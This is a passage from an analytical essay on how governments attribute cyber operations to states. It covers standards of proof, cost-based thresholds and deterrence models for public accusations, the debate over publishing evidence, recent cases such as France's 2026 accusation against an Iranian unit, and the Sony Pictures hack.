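Researchers have tried to rank the standards of proof in the ICJ's decisions. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three, including prima facie evidence and preponderance. Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, contrasts the "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence that the court requires for grave allegations with the "sufficient" evidence it accepts elsewhere. The court has not yet ruled on any cyber operation, but one that stole files would presumably fall under a lower standard, while one that killed people might require stronger evidence.

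### Reasonableness and the risk of error

Most governments will never have to defend an attribution before the ICJ. The best-known guidance for attributions made outside court is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which legal experts set out how they think existing international law applies to cyber operations. It is influential but not legally binding.

The manual requires a state considering a response to "act as reasonable States would in the same or similar circumstances." Reasonableness depends on how reliable, plentiful, direct and specific the information is, and on the importance of the right at stake. The manual also calls for greater confidence in the evidence when the breach is graver.

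Governments' standards are just as loose. Germany wants "a sufficient level of confidence" and New Zealand wants a victim state to be "sufficiently confident". Estonia says states need only what is reasonable, not absolute certainty. The Netherlands would vary the proof required with the seriousness of the breach and of the planned countermeasure. Brazil warns against using the difficulty of tracing cyber operations as an excuse to lower the standard. The United States said in 2021 that standards of proof may matter in court but do not apply when a state decides for itself how to respond, because it then "acts as its own judge of the facts". It accepted that the state must still act reasonably.

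A careful government can still blame the wrong state. Suppose State A investigates thoroughly, concludes that State B attacked its banks, and suspends payments it owes B under a treaty, but later learns that State C forged the evidence. According to the CCDCOE guide, A has committed a wrongful act, even though it applied the reasonableness standard correctly. The guide cites the International Law Commission, which wrote that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it turns out to be mistaken. An earlier version of CCDCOE's *Attribution* described this as the view of a majority of the manual's experts, so some presumably disagreed.

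The rule on error partly substitutes for a standard of proof, because a government that is liable for its mistakes has a reason to check its evidence, whatever the official threshold. But the rule covers only countermeasures. A government that merely makes a false statement risks its reputation, and may lose little of it if nobody can prove the statement false.

### Davis's proposal

In a 2022 paper for the NATO centre, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, Jeremy Davis says he thinks the present rules are backwards because they demand more certainty about attribution for countermeasures than for self-defence. Countermeasures are supposed to stop short of force, yet the law excuses no error in attributing the act that prompts them, which Davis thinks amounts to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Self-defence can involve force, but the law accepts a reasonable mistake. A state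 that makes a reasonable mistake could therefore be in less legal trouble for bombing the wrong country than for suspending a treaty with it.

One proposal is that the standard of proof should rise with the severity of the response. A preponderance of the evidence would be enough for countermeasures, while self-defence would require clear and convincing evidence. Everyone could then judge an attribution, and the response to it, by the same test.

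The principle of a sliding scale tied to the severity of the response has a lot of support, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the prevailing view. The particular standards are harder to defend. The present rule determines who is liable for mistakes, which is different from setting a standard of proof. Under it, a state that was 99.9 percent sure but wrong is liable, while one that guessed correctly is not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would not have protected the first state, so it's misleading to say that the law now requires it. If Davis's standard also excused honest mistakes, an innocent state could suffer a countermeasure and have no claim to compensation, because another state had thought it slightly more likely than not to be guilty.

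*Oil Platforms* also casts doubt on his account of self-defence. The court asked whether the United States had proved that Iran attacked it, not whether a reasonable government would have thought so in October 1987. A state that relies on a reasonable mistake might therefore lose at the International Court of Justice even if sympathetic allies accept its argument.

The European co-authors in Chen and colleagues would object to any fixed standard, because international law doesn't prescribe one outside a court. Their Chinese co-authors want a threshold for countermeasures and self-defence, and cite Davis in support, but they are unsure that anyone can define it clearly. That doubt seems justified, because two governments could both adopt "clear and convincing" when one means 70 percent certainty and the other means 90 percent, with no judge to correct either.

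Davis's scale also gives strange results when extended to a public accusation alone, which is milder than any countermeasure. If the standard keeps falling and drops below a preponderance of the evidence, a government could accuse a state it thought was probably innocent.

### A threshold based on costs

Another way to choose a threshold is to compare the harm from falsely accusing a state with the harm from staying silent about a real operation. In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered intruders in military networks while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators initially blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, according to Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Publicly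 accusing Iraq and then attacking it would have been a very serious mistake.

Let p be the probability that the suspected state is guilty. Let F be the harm from a false accusation, and S the harm from silence when the charge is true. Assume at first that a true accusation does no harm, and neither does silence when the charge is false.

If the government accuses, it pays F whenever the state is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, it pays S whenever the state is guilty, so its expected cost is p × S. It should accuse when accusing costs less:

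(1 − p) × F < p × S

F < p × (F + S)

p > F / (F + S)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false accusation is relative to silence. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, the same as a balance of probabilities. A government that insists on 90 percent acts as if a false accusation were nine times as bad as silence, and one that insists on 99 percent acts as if it were ninety-nine times as bad.

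In one hypothetical case, intruders are still active in the control systems of several water companies, and the national cyber agency suspects a neighbour's military. Naming the neighbour would help other companies work out what the intruders want and would bring in allies who have dealt with the same unit. A mistake would mean a humiliating retraction and some months of bad relations. On an arbitrary scale, the government puts the harm of a false accusation (F) at 30 and the harm of staying silent when its suspicion is right (S) at 20. The threshold for naming the neighbour is then F / (F + S) = 30 / 50, or 60 percent confidence.

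In the second case, a nuclear-armed rival may have stolen personnel files two years ago. The intruders have left, and an accusation won't bring the files back. But under a new law the government must impose broad trade sanctions on any state it names, and the rival would retaliate. F is now 190 and S is 10, so the threshold is 95 percent. An attribution that is 62 percent likely to be correct, like the earlier four-link chain, would barely justify an accusation in the first case and fall far short in the second.

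Under the formula, a graver charge does not always need stronger proof. Suppose the rival in the second case had instead planted malware in the power grid and might still use it. A false accusation would be worse than before, so F might rise to 300. But silence could leave allies unprepared for a blackout, so S might rise to 200. The threshold would then fall to 60 percent. A graver charge raises the threshold only if it increases the harm from a false accusation proportionally more than the harm from silence. This is often the case for a court judging past events, but less often for a government expecting another attack.

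### Other options

Governments have options besides accusing or staying silent, such as waiting. Suppose the government in the personnel-files case is 80 percent sure. The expected loss is 0.2 × 190 = 38 from accusing and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from permanent silence. If another month's work would settle the question, and the delay would cause a loss of 3 if the rival is guilty, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Waiting is much less attractive in the case of the water companies because the intruders are still inside.

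The government could also warn the rival privately. Suppose a private warning results in a loss of 5 if the rival is innocent and 4 if it is guilty, since the warning might accomplish some of what a public accusation would. A warning is then better than silence once the government is about 45 percent sure of the rival's guilt, and better than a public accusation until it is about 98 percent sure. The private option raises the threshold for going public because silence is no longer the only alternative.

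A partial statement works similarly. The cyber agency could publish the intruders' internet addresses and malware without naming a state. If this gave the water companies most of the protection they need, the harm from withholding the name might fall from 20 to 5, and the threshold for naming the neighbour would rise from 60 percent to 86 percent. This is a good argument for publishing technical indicators early and naming the state later, if at all.

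The formula's starting assumption is also too optimistic, because even a true accusation can do harm, for instance by exposing a source or provoking retaliation. If that harm exceeds S, the government should keep quiet even when it is certain. The formula leaves open whose losses to count. A falsely accused state bears much of the harm, so a government that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too low.

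### When blaming pays

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a formal model centred on the usefulness of an accusation. In its "blame game", the victim of an attack must decide whether to blame the attacker publicly. Only some attackers are vulnerable to blame, either because the victim can retaliate or because exposure would hurt them.

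Let v be the victim's estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim g, and blaming an invulnerable one costs it C, perhaps because it looks weak. Doing nothing costs n, for example in public anger. The expected payoff from blaming is v × g − (1 − v) × C, and the payoff from doing nothing is −n. The victim should therefore blame when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

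This looks like the earlier threshold, but it uses v, the probability that blame will work, instead of p, the probability that the suspect is guilty. When Israel destroyed a Syrian nuclear facility under construction, Syria probably knew who had done it but did not accuse Israel straight away. Edwards and colleagues explain this by Syria's inability to make an accusation damaging.

Public anger lowers the model's threshold for blame, even if the evidence hasn't changed. With g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, the victim should blame the attacker if it is more than 50 percent sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold drops to 20 percent. Edwards and colleagues think that growing public pressure helped lead the United States to blame Russia for the 2016 election hacking, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. Their model doesn't include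 the consequences of blaming an innocent state, so it can help a government decide whether an accusation is worth making but not whether its evidence is good enough.

### When certainty weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues model retaliation by a defender with imperfect evidence about which of several possible attackers was responsible. If the defender retaliates against the guilty party, it gains y, a number between 0 and 1. If it retaliates against an innocent one, it loses 1 − y. It should retaliate when the probability it assigns to a suspect's guilt is above 1 − y. This is the same threshold as F / (F + S), with F equal to 1 − y and S equal to y.

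The model also includes the attackers' reactions, which the simple formula leaves out. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less, so the others can attack more safely. Alexander Wolitzky, a co-author of the paper, told MIT News that an instinct to retaliate against Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran impunity. A government that always suspects the same states first will therefore encourage attacks by others, even if it sets its threshold correctly.

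Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues imagine that American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States retaliates when it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked, and that North Korea is behind 80 percent of the attacks from its servers. At first the United States retaliates after all of them. Then analysts learn that the snippet appears in half of North Korea's attacks. Finding it makes them certain, but when it is missing, the probability that North Korea is responsible falls from 80 to 67 percent, and the United States holds back. North Korea now escapes retaliation for half of its attacks, which gives it a reason to launch more.

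In a second example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but what it does detect is clear enough to act on. Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 percent. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they appear to come from Saudi Arabia. It can no longer be sure enough to retaliate against either country, and both start attacking at every opportunity. The improved detection leaves Iran worse off because it also makes Iran less certain who was responsible. Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms, always help in this model.

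Part of the trouble is that the defender decides whether to retaliate only after each attack. A defender that could commit in advance would do better, and *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. These results concern retaliation, so they apply to a public statement only to the extent that the statement hurts the accused. A government that names North Korea and does nothing else probably deters very little, however confident it is.

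The backfiring results also depend on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. In the model, if a government improves its attribution without their knowledge, the extra information can only help it. A government that wants to show off its skill at attribution therefore has to consider what its adversaries will learn. But Edwards and colleagues point out that governments have an incentive to exaggerate that skill to deter attacks, so a government's claim to be certain is weak evidence that it is.

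## Whether a government must show its evidence

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that accusations of cyber wrongdoing against a state "should be substantiated". Another group repeated this in 2021, and the General Assembly welcomed both reports. This is the closest thing to an agreed international rule on evidence for cyber accusations, but it is weaker than it appears.

UN negotiators use "should" for recommendations. The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the final report of a later working group, says that states "must not" intervene in each other's internal affairs, which is a legal rule, but "should not" knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, which is a voluntary norm. The experts also didn't specify who has to see the evidence, so a government that shows its file only to the accused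 state's ambassador has arguably substantiated the charge. They were writing about wrongful acts, and lawyers generally think that international law doesn't prohibit espionage, so an accusation of ordinary spying may fall outside the sentence. CCDCOE draws the usual conclusion that a state alleging a wrongful act should substantiate it but has no legal obligation to publish the evidence.

The working group, open to every UN member, met from 2021 to 2025. It reaffirmed the earlier reports and added nothing on evidence for attributions, though its members argued about the subject repeatedly. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a study of those debates for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes attribution as divisive throughout. Russia said that states must substantiate every accusation of unlawful activity. Russia and Iran argued that nobody should hold a state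 responsible without technical evidence, and both wanted a binding treaty. Australia, Denmark and France held that international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence.

The Russian and Iranian demand for technical evidence is stricter than it sounds. If such evidence were always necessary, a government with a recording of a minister ordering an attack could not accuse anyone unless the hackers had also left useful traces.

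China's delegates suggested that it might be premature to discuss countermeasures while questions about attribution remained open. The Chinese and European lawyers in Chen and colleagues differ over thresholds but agree that states must substantiate their allegations.

A permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) transcribes its members' July 2026 debate on international law. Costa Rica called for good practices and "voluntary transparency", and Malawi said that attribution to a state must rest on international law and "credible evidence". Neither asked that governments be required to publish their evidence. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements on information security, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

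### What governments think they owe

The table gives the main national positions. The American and British ones come from speeches by senior government lawyers, Brian Egan and Jeremy Wright, quoted in Just Security's *Cyberattack Attribution and International Law*.

| State | Year | Position on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2016 | No legal obligation to reveal evidence before acting on an attribution |
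| United Kingdom | 2018 | No legal obligation to disclose the information behind an attribution |
| France | 2019 | No legal requirement, though publishing evidence helps to legitimise an attribution |
| Netherlands | 2019 | No legal obligation to publish |
| Israel | 2020 | Disclosure is entirely at the state's discretion |
| Germany | 2021 | No general duty to publish detailed evidence, but accusers should give information and reasoning |
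| Brazil | 2021 | States must substantiate attributions, however hard the tracing is |
| Canada | 2022 | No obligation to give the basis for an attribution publicly |

CCDCOE also lists Finland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland among the states that deny a duty to publish evidence. The European Union told the July 2026 session that more than a hundred states have set out, alone or through a regional body, how they think international law applies to cyber operations. South Korea, which published its position in July 2025, told the same session that existing law was sufficient.

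Brazil's position is compatible with the others, because a state can substantiate a charge without publishing anything. Germany's statement is the most useful of these because it distinguishes between substantiating a charge and publishing the evidence. It denies any legal duty to publish evidence but supports the experts' 2015 statement that accusations should be substantiated. It adds that an accuser should try to clarify the allegations with the accused state if circumstances permit.

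Egan's statement covers responses as well as accusations, since he denied any obligation to reveal evidence "prior to taking appropriate action". Germany likewise thinks its view generally applies to responses. A government could therefore take countermeasures without showing the public why it thinks the target is guilty. It would still be liable for a mistake, but the target might struggle to prove that it made one.

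These denials also affect how the law develops. A practice becomes customary international law only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. Governments now often publish some evidence when they accuse another state. But as Eichensehr explains, the American, British, French and Dutch statements stop that practice from becoming law, because a state that calls disclosure a policy choice is not acting from a sense of legal duty.

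### The case for a duty to publish

Eichensehr thinks these governments are being shortsighted. She proposes requiring any government that publicly attributes a cyber operation to another state to publish enough evidence for outsiders to cross-check the claim, for example by repeating the analysis or combining the evidence with information they already have. Her model is a report by the security firm Mandiant on a Chinese military hacking unit, which explained its reasoning and included technical appendices that others could use. The hack of the Democratic National Committee is another good example. After CrowdStrike published its attribution, several rival firms examined malware samples and internet addresses and reached the same conclusion.

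She compares the amount of evidence required to a preponderance, but adds that outsiders must be able to verify it. This would be the minimum, and severe responses would require more evidence. The duty to show evidence would not apply to a warning that blames a state without naming it, or to an indictment of a hacker that does not mention his government.

Her argument depends on five claims.

1. Public accusations supply much of what people know about how states behave in cyberspace, and legal rules develop from that knowledge.
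2. Outsiders can't correct a false accusation if they have no evidence to examine.
3. Governments can often publish enough without destroying their intelligence sources.
4. Accusers who have to publish will make fewer mistakes.
5. A legal duty would achieve this more reliably than voluntary disclosure.

Eichensehr uses a hypothetical to show how a false accusation could distort the law. State A suffers a blackout in a major city and wrongly blames State B without giving evidence, so B has nothing specific to refute. A then cites the supposed attack as proof that states treat power grids as legitimate targets, and uses that to excuse its own attacks. Under Eichensehr's rule, other states would have grounds to disregard A's claim.

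The example is a little contrived. One disputed blackout would be weak evidence of what states generally do, and accusers seldom claim that an operation broke international law. But the second claim doesn't need such an elaborate example. An innocent government has an obvious interest in seeing the evidence against it, and so does anyone deciding whether to join sanctions.

### Who would be persuaded

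Publishing evidence can still be useful even though the accused will usually deny everything, because its main use is to persuade other countries. Close allies may need little persuading. In February 2020 the Czech foreign ministry condemned cyberattacks on Georgia that its allies had blamed on Russia. It admitted that it did not have "the primary forensic evidence" but saw no reason to doubt the allies' assessment.

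A bare accusation persuades allies more than suspicious governments, and the likelihood ratio that investigators use to weigh clues also shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two foreign ministries each start with a 50 percent estimate that the accused state is guilty. The allied ministry believes the accuser would make this charge 60 percent of the time if it were true and 3 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 20, so the accusation alone raises its estimate to about 95 percent. A more suspicious ministry accepts the 60 percent figure but thinks the accuser would make a false charge 20 percent of the time, so the ratio is 3 and its estimate rises only to 75 percent.

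The suspicious ministry could instead ignore the accusation and examine the published evidence. If that evidence is ten times as likely to exist when the accused is guilty as when it is innocent, the ministry's estimate of guilt rises to 91 percent. The ministry no longer has to trust the accuser's judgment, but it does have to be convinced that the evidence is genuine. Eichensehr concedes that governments can fake evidence too.

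Some countries will remain undecided whatever evidence is published, because they trade with the accused state or depend on it for weapons. Publication can help with governments that are open to persuasion and with independent experts, whose doubts can do a lot of damage to a thinly supported accusation, as the United States found after the Sony hack.

### Sources, methods and lessons for attackers

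The most serious objection to requiring governments to publish their evidence is that publication can cut off the sources behind an accusation. If a government releases an intercepted call, the people on it will change how they communicate. If it quotes a document that only six officials had seen, one of them may go to prison. The accuser also loses evidence about future operations, perhaps including a warning that would have allowed it to stop one.

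Eichensehr accepts that some governments will have to keep quiet for this reason. But she points out that the United States has made detailed accusations without giving away too much, and that private firms attribute operations without secret government sources. Governments can use the firms' evidence instead of their own.

This shows that governments can sometimes disclose their evidence, but the published cases are a biased sample because governments chose them. In October 2018 the Dutch could release a great deal about a Russian military intelligence operation because the operatives had come to the Netherlands, whereas most hackers work from their own countries. Eichensehr also wants outsiders to be able to confirm or debunk the whole attribution, including the link to the state, but the best evidence for that link is often what a government most needs to keep secret.

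Attackers can also learn from published evidence what gave them away. An intruder who learns that investigators recognised his server will rent another, and forgers can copy any code that investigators publish. Eichensehr notes that a state accused of hacking might value finding out what its victim knows, and she offers this as a reason for states that hack to accept some disclosure. It is equally a reason for victims to resist disclosure.

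The best reply is that defenders need some of the same information, and an attacker will notice anyway when hundreds of companies remove his malware, so publishing a description of it tells him little he wouldn't soon discover. This argument supports publishing details of malware and internet addresses, but not intercepted communications.

### Fewer accusations, and a legal duty

A duty to publish evidence would probably prevent some true accusations. It would be hardest on countries with small intelligence services, which may know who attacked them only because an ally told them. Eichensehr would rather have fewer accusations that are credible than more that are unreliable. She also thinks that a clear standard might encourage some governments to make accusations, because they would know how much evidence they needed to be believed. She suggests that an international body could investigate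 on behalf of weaker states.

Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The argument for fewer accusations also depends on silence about a real attack being fairly harmless, which varies from case to case. Eichensehr's exemption for warnings that name no state would reduce the harm, because a government could still alert defenders immediately.

Her claim about accuracy is more convincing. Officials who know that rivals will examine their reasoning have a strong incentive to check it first. American regulators already work this way. They must explain their decisions because a court may review them.

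Eichensehr argues that a requirement to show evidence should be law rather than policy, because a government can abandon a policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, and one government's policy doesn't bind another. A customary rule would also bind states new to public attribution, including any that might accuse the United States. She suspects that the United States and its allies fear having to publish more than they do now, but argues that they should help write the standard while their own practice can shape it. Otherwise other states may write it for them, or detailed reports from security firms may lead the public to expect more evidence than governments can provide, much as television dramas are said to have raised jurors' expectations of forensic science.

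Outsiders could at least see easily whether a government had published any evidence, but agreeing on whether it had published enough would be harder, because that depends on who is checking. A firm that has followed a hacking group for years might confirm an attribution from a few internet addresses, while a small foreign ministry could do nothing with them. The exemptions also give governments a reason to be vague. A government could call hackers "linked to" a country, let newspapers draw the obvious conclusion, and say that it had never accused the state.

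The proposal therefore seems sound as a norm that accusers should explain their reasons and release whatever technical evidence they safely can. It is harder to defend as a strict legal duty, because it would silence some governments whose best evidence is conclusive but secret.

### Between silence and full publication

A government can release technical indicators without saying how it connected them to a state. Outside analysts can then test whether one group carried out several intrusions, but they usually cannot determine who that group works for.

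Governments can share more sensitive evidence in private briefings. An ally's intelligence service may be able to challenge the analysis or compare it with its own intercepts, which makes its support worth more than a statement like the Czech one. But sharing the evidence more widely increases the risk of leaks, and the public still has to trust claims it cannot check.

The accuser can also brief the accused government. If that government is innocent, it could then offer server logs or point to a mistake, which is the sort of clarification Germany has in mind. But a guilty government would learn what the accuser knows, so the accuser may prefer to share only the technical evidence.

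A declassified summary gives the conclusions of a secret assessment, the analysts' confidence in them, and as much of the reasoning as officials are willing to release. In January 2017, for instance, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence assessed with "high confidence" that Russian military intelligence had passed stolen Democratic Party material to WikiLeaks. Readers of such a summary can look for gaps in the argument, but they can't check the evidence.

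Governments can also publish their evidence later. The United States blamed Russia for the election hacking in a short statement in October 2016 and imposed sanctions afterwards. It released much more detail in July 2018, in an indictment of individual Russian officers. With WannaCry, too, it made the accusation first and published the details later. Delay gives an agency time to protect a source or finish using it, but other governments may have to decide on sanctions long before they see the evidence. Still, officials who expect to publish their evidence have a reason to be careful when they first make the accusation, and a government could strengthen that incentive by announcing a date for reviewing what it can release.

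### Three recent cases

In August 2025 the US cyber agency CISA and its American and foreign partners issued an advisory about Chinese "state-sponsored" hackers. The hackers were exploiting weaknesses in routers, especially those of telecoms companies, to get long-term access to networks around the world. The advisory drew on investigations up to July 2025. CISA said its indicators overlapped with private firms' reporting on several groups, including Salt Typhoon and GhostEmperor.

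Because of that overlap, a firm that has found the same addresses or files in its own investigations can confirm that it and the advisory are describing the same intruders. The overlap can't confirm who ordered the intrusions. The advisory addressed that question by naming three Chinese companies as suppliers to China's intelligence services. This gave journalists and researchers a lead to pursue in company records, though a supplier's name alone doesn't show who directed an intrusion.

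A year later the NSA (2026), the FBI and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force published an advisory on QTFY, a "China-linked" hacking group that began in 2018. According to the NSA's announcement, the group's QScan tool finds and breaks into vulnerable devices, while QTRouter disguises the hackers' traffic as that of legitimate users. The group has also traded malware on freelance hacking networks and taken part in markets for hacking contracts. The agencies provided indicators so that organisations could search for intrusions.

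"China-linked" is a weaker claim than "state-sponsored". The announcement did not say whether the Chinese government had directed QTFY, paid it or just tolerated it, so it barely counts as a public attribution under the definition used here. The cautious wording may accurately describe a contractor whose clients are unclear, since a freelance group might work for a ministry one month and a criminal the next. But it also leaves the public unsure what the agencies are alleging, and therefore what evidence to ask for.

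France made a much more specific accusation on 9 November 2026, when it blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for hacks four weeks earlier. The hackers had changed the settings of refrigeration equipment at about 700 shops and other retail sites, spoiling millions of euros' worth of food and starting at least 15 fires (Jones, 2026, *France attributes grocery hacks to Iran-backed threat actors*). France summoned Iran's ambassador and promised European sanctions.

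The government's cyber response centre published a report the same day, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). It named the unit's commanders and gave four reasons for blaming it:

- The attackers' infrastructure had also scanned Schneider Electric industrial equipment, using techniques that the unit had used since at least April 2026.
- The attackers used FOFA, a search tool for internet-connected devices that the unit regularly uses.
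- CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet associated with the unit, publicised the attack from 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi in the infrastructure.

The Paris prosecutor added that some internet addresses led to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua's *La France accuse l'Iran d'être responsable de la cyberattaque contre les frigos* (2026). Poireault's *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (2026) reports that prosecutors have also opened a judicial investigation into the unit's leaders and that France has requested international arrest warrants.

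None of the four clues is strong alone. Anyone can use FOFA, and an impostor could leave some Farsi behind. The scanning technique relied on Modbus, a standard protocol for industrial equipment. A propaganda outlet might celebrate an attack that somebody else carried out, particularly once the spoiled food was in the news. One capable forger could have arranged the three technical clues, and CyberbanNews could then have supplied the fourth by celebrating the attack. The unit's record is more persuasive. It had claimed a sabotage campaign in March and April 2026 that affected Israeli refrigeration equipment, among other targets. Refrigeration equipment is an unusual target to attack twice, although a forger could have learned from the public claim whom to imitate.

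The French coordination centre behind the report includes the country's foreign and domestic intelligence services, so France may have better evidence than it released. The published case makes Iranian responsibility plausible, but it doesn't justify near certainty for a reader who doesn't trust those services.

| | Chinese actors, August 2025 | QTFY, August 2026 | Iran, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
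| The accusation | State-sponsored hacking | Hacking by a China-linked group | Sabotage by a named unit of the Revolutionary Guards |
| Help for outside analysts | Technical indicators that overlap with firms' reports | Technical indicators and named tools | Descriptions of the attackers' methods |
| Public link to the state | Companies that supply Chinese intelligence | No state role specified in the announcement | Four clues, named commanders and the unit's record |

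France explained its reasoning better than the American agencies did when they announced their advisories, but it gave outside analysts less data to check. CERT-FR described the attackers' infrastructure without listing its addresses, so security firms couldn't search their own records for them. Publishing even a few addresses after the attackers had abandoned them would have made the accusation easier to check, with little harm to French intelligence.

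## Sony Pictures: an accusation with the evidence held back

On 21 November 2014, senior staff at the film studio Sony Pictures received an email demanding money. Three days later, employees who logged in saw a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. Their computers played gunshots and a scream while malware overwrote the hard drives. Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations to contain the damage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), which an FBI agent swore three and a half years later.

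Sony had planned a Christmas Day release for *The Interview*, a comedy about a CIA plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. On 16 December the hackers warned people to stay away from cinemas showing it and to remember 11 September 2001. Large cinema chains refused to show the film and Sony cancelled the release, though it put the film online a week later. In *US accuses North Korea of Sony hack*, Stumme (2014) reported that a North Korean envoy again denied any involvement.

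The FBI blamed the North Korean government on 19 December, 25 days after the malware struck. It gave three grounds, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*:

- The malware that deleted Sony's data resembled other malware that the FBI "knows North Korean actors previously developed". The similarities included lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods.
- Internet addresses associated with known North Korean infrastructure had communicated with addresses written into the malware.
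- The tools resembled those used in March 2013 against South Korean banks and media outlets, an attack that the FBI also blamed on North Korea.

The FBI added that it could not share everything because it had to protect its sources and methods.

All three grounds depend on earlier attributions. Security researchers had samples of the Sony malware and could look for similarities to older malware themselves, but they couldn't check the FBI's claim to know who had written the older malware.

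### The skeptics

Several well-known security experts were unconvinced. Marc Rogers, who worked at the internet company CloudFlare and ran security for the hacker conference DEF CON, argued that shared code proved little because hackers copy, sell and leak malware. He looked up the addresses written into the Sony malware and found that many belonged to proxies, computers that relay other people's traffic, and that anyone could have used them. The malware also contained the names of thousands of Sony computers, which suggested to him that someone inside the company had helped.

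Rogers found the motive suspicious too. The hackers' first email asked for money and didn't mention *The Interview*. They first complained publicly about the film on 8 December, after journalists had suggested that North Korea might be taking revenge for it. The hackers may have got the idea from the news.

Jeffrey Carr, who ran the security firm Taia Global, questioned whether a North Korean internet address showed that the North Korean government was responsible. The country's internet provider was a joint venture with a Thai company, so an outsider might have broken in through that company. Carr's firm also studied the mistakes in the hackers' English and thought they were more typical of a Russian speaker than a Korean one.

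Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, was most concerned about the secret evidence. He noted that the FBI had based its conclusion only "in part" on the published grounds, and guessed that the National Security Agency might have intercepted North Korean communications about planning the attack. But he added that he could have made the same guess about intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

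The security firm Norse blamed disgruntled employees, who it thought had begun the attack in stages as early as July. Its chief executive, Sam Glines, told CNN on 27 December that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible for orchestrating or initiating the attack. In Norse's account, North Korea had only praised it once it was public.

The objections about malware and addresses were reasonable in December 2014. They showed that the published evidence was weak, though they gave no reason to think North Korea innocent. Carr's language study was weaker, since it used a few short messages whose writers could have made mistakes on purpose.

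The hackers did not mention the film until after their first email, which was puzzling but a poor reason to reject the accusation. North Korea's state news agency had denounced the film that summer as "reckless US provocative insanity" and threatened a "merciless response", so the country's motive was already public. A government that wanted to hide its role would also have had a reason not to mention the film at first.

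Norse's theory was hard to justify even then. The firm had started by searching the stolen personnel files for technically skilled people whom Sony had laid off. A search like that would probably turn up a suspect at any large company. Norse also claimed more certainty than the FBI, with much less access to the evidence.

### The FBI director's reply

On 2 January 2015 the United States imposed new sanctions on North Korea in response to the attack. Five days later FBI director James Comey gave more details at a conference in New York. *FBI Director Offers New Clues Accusing North Korea Of Sony Hack*, an Associated Press report published by Talking Points Memo, described his remarks as part of the administration's effort to answer persistent skepticism.

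According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI*, Comey said that the hackers had nearly always used proxies when they sent emails and posted statements, but that "several times they got sloppy" and connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. Hackett's *FBI director* (2015) reported that Comey had "very high confidence" in the attribution. Comey said that the skeptics did not have the facts that he had.

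This was better evidence than a resemblance between two pieces of malware, because it came from the operators' own mistakes. But Comey didn't publish the addresses or any logs. Dark Reading's *FBI Director Says Sloppy North Korean Hackers Gave Themselves Away* noted that the traffic might have started elsewhere and only passed through North Korean servers. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Further Evidence Pointing to North Korea as Sony Hacker* (2015) pointed out that the claim was about the people who took credit for the attack, who need not have been the people who broke in. This left a fairly small gap in the evidence, since some of the emails linked to data stolen from Sony, so the senders at least had access to it.

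On 18 January *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Former officials told the paper that the agency had got in through Chinese networks and through connections in Malaysia that North Korean hackers liked to use. They said this access had helped convince President Obama that North Korea was responsible.

If the report was right, it explained why the government was so sure and why it had published so little. It also suggested limits to what the NSA could see, since the agency had reportedly noticed the first phishing emails to Sony in September without realising how serious they were. The report gave outsiders reason to believe that better evidence existed, but they couldn't examine it and had to rely on anonymous officials' descriptions.

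### Operation Blockbuster

The first large public study came from private companies. In February 2016 the American security firm Novetta and a group of other firms published "Operation Blockbuster". They searched large collections of malware for programs that shared distinctive code with the malware from the Sony attack. They found more than 45 families of related tools, some dating from 2009 or earlier, and called the people behind them the Lazarus Group.

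This weakened Norse's theory, because a laid-off employee might have broken into Sony in 2014 but was unlikely to have spent the previous five years attacking targets in South Korea. Novetta concluded that an established and well-resourced group had carried out the attack, and thought its findings could support the FBI's accusation. It did not itself blame North Korea, because shared code could not show who the programmers worked for.

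### The case against Park Jin Hyok

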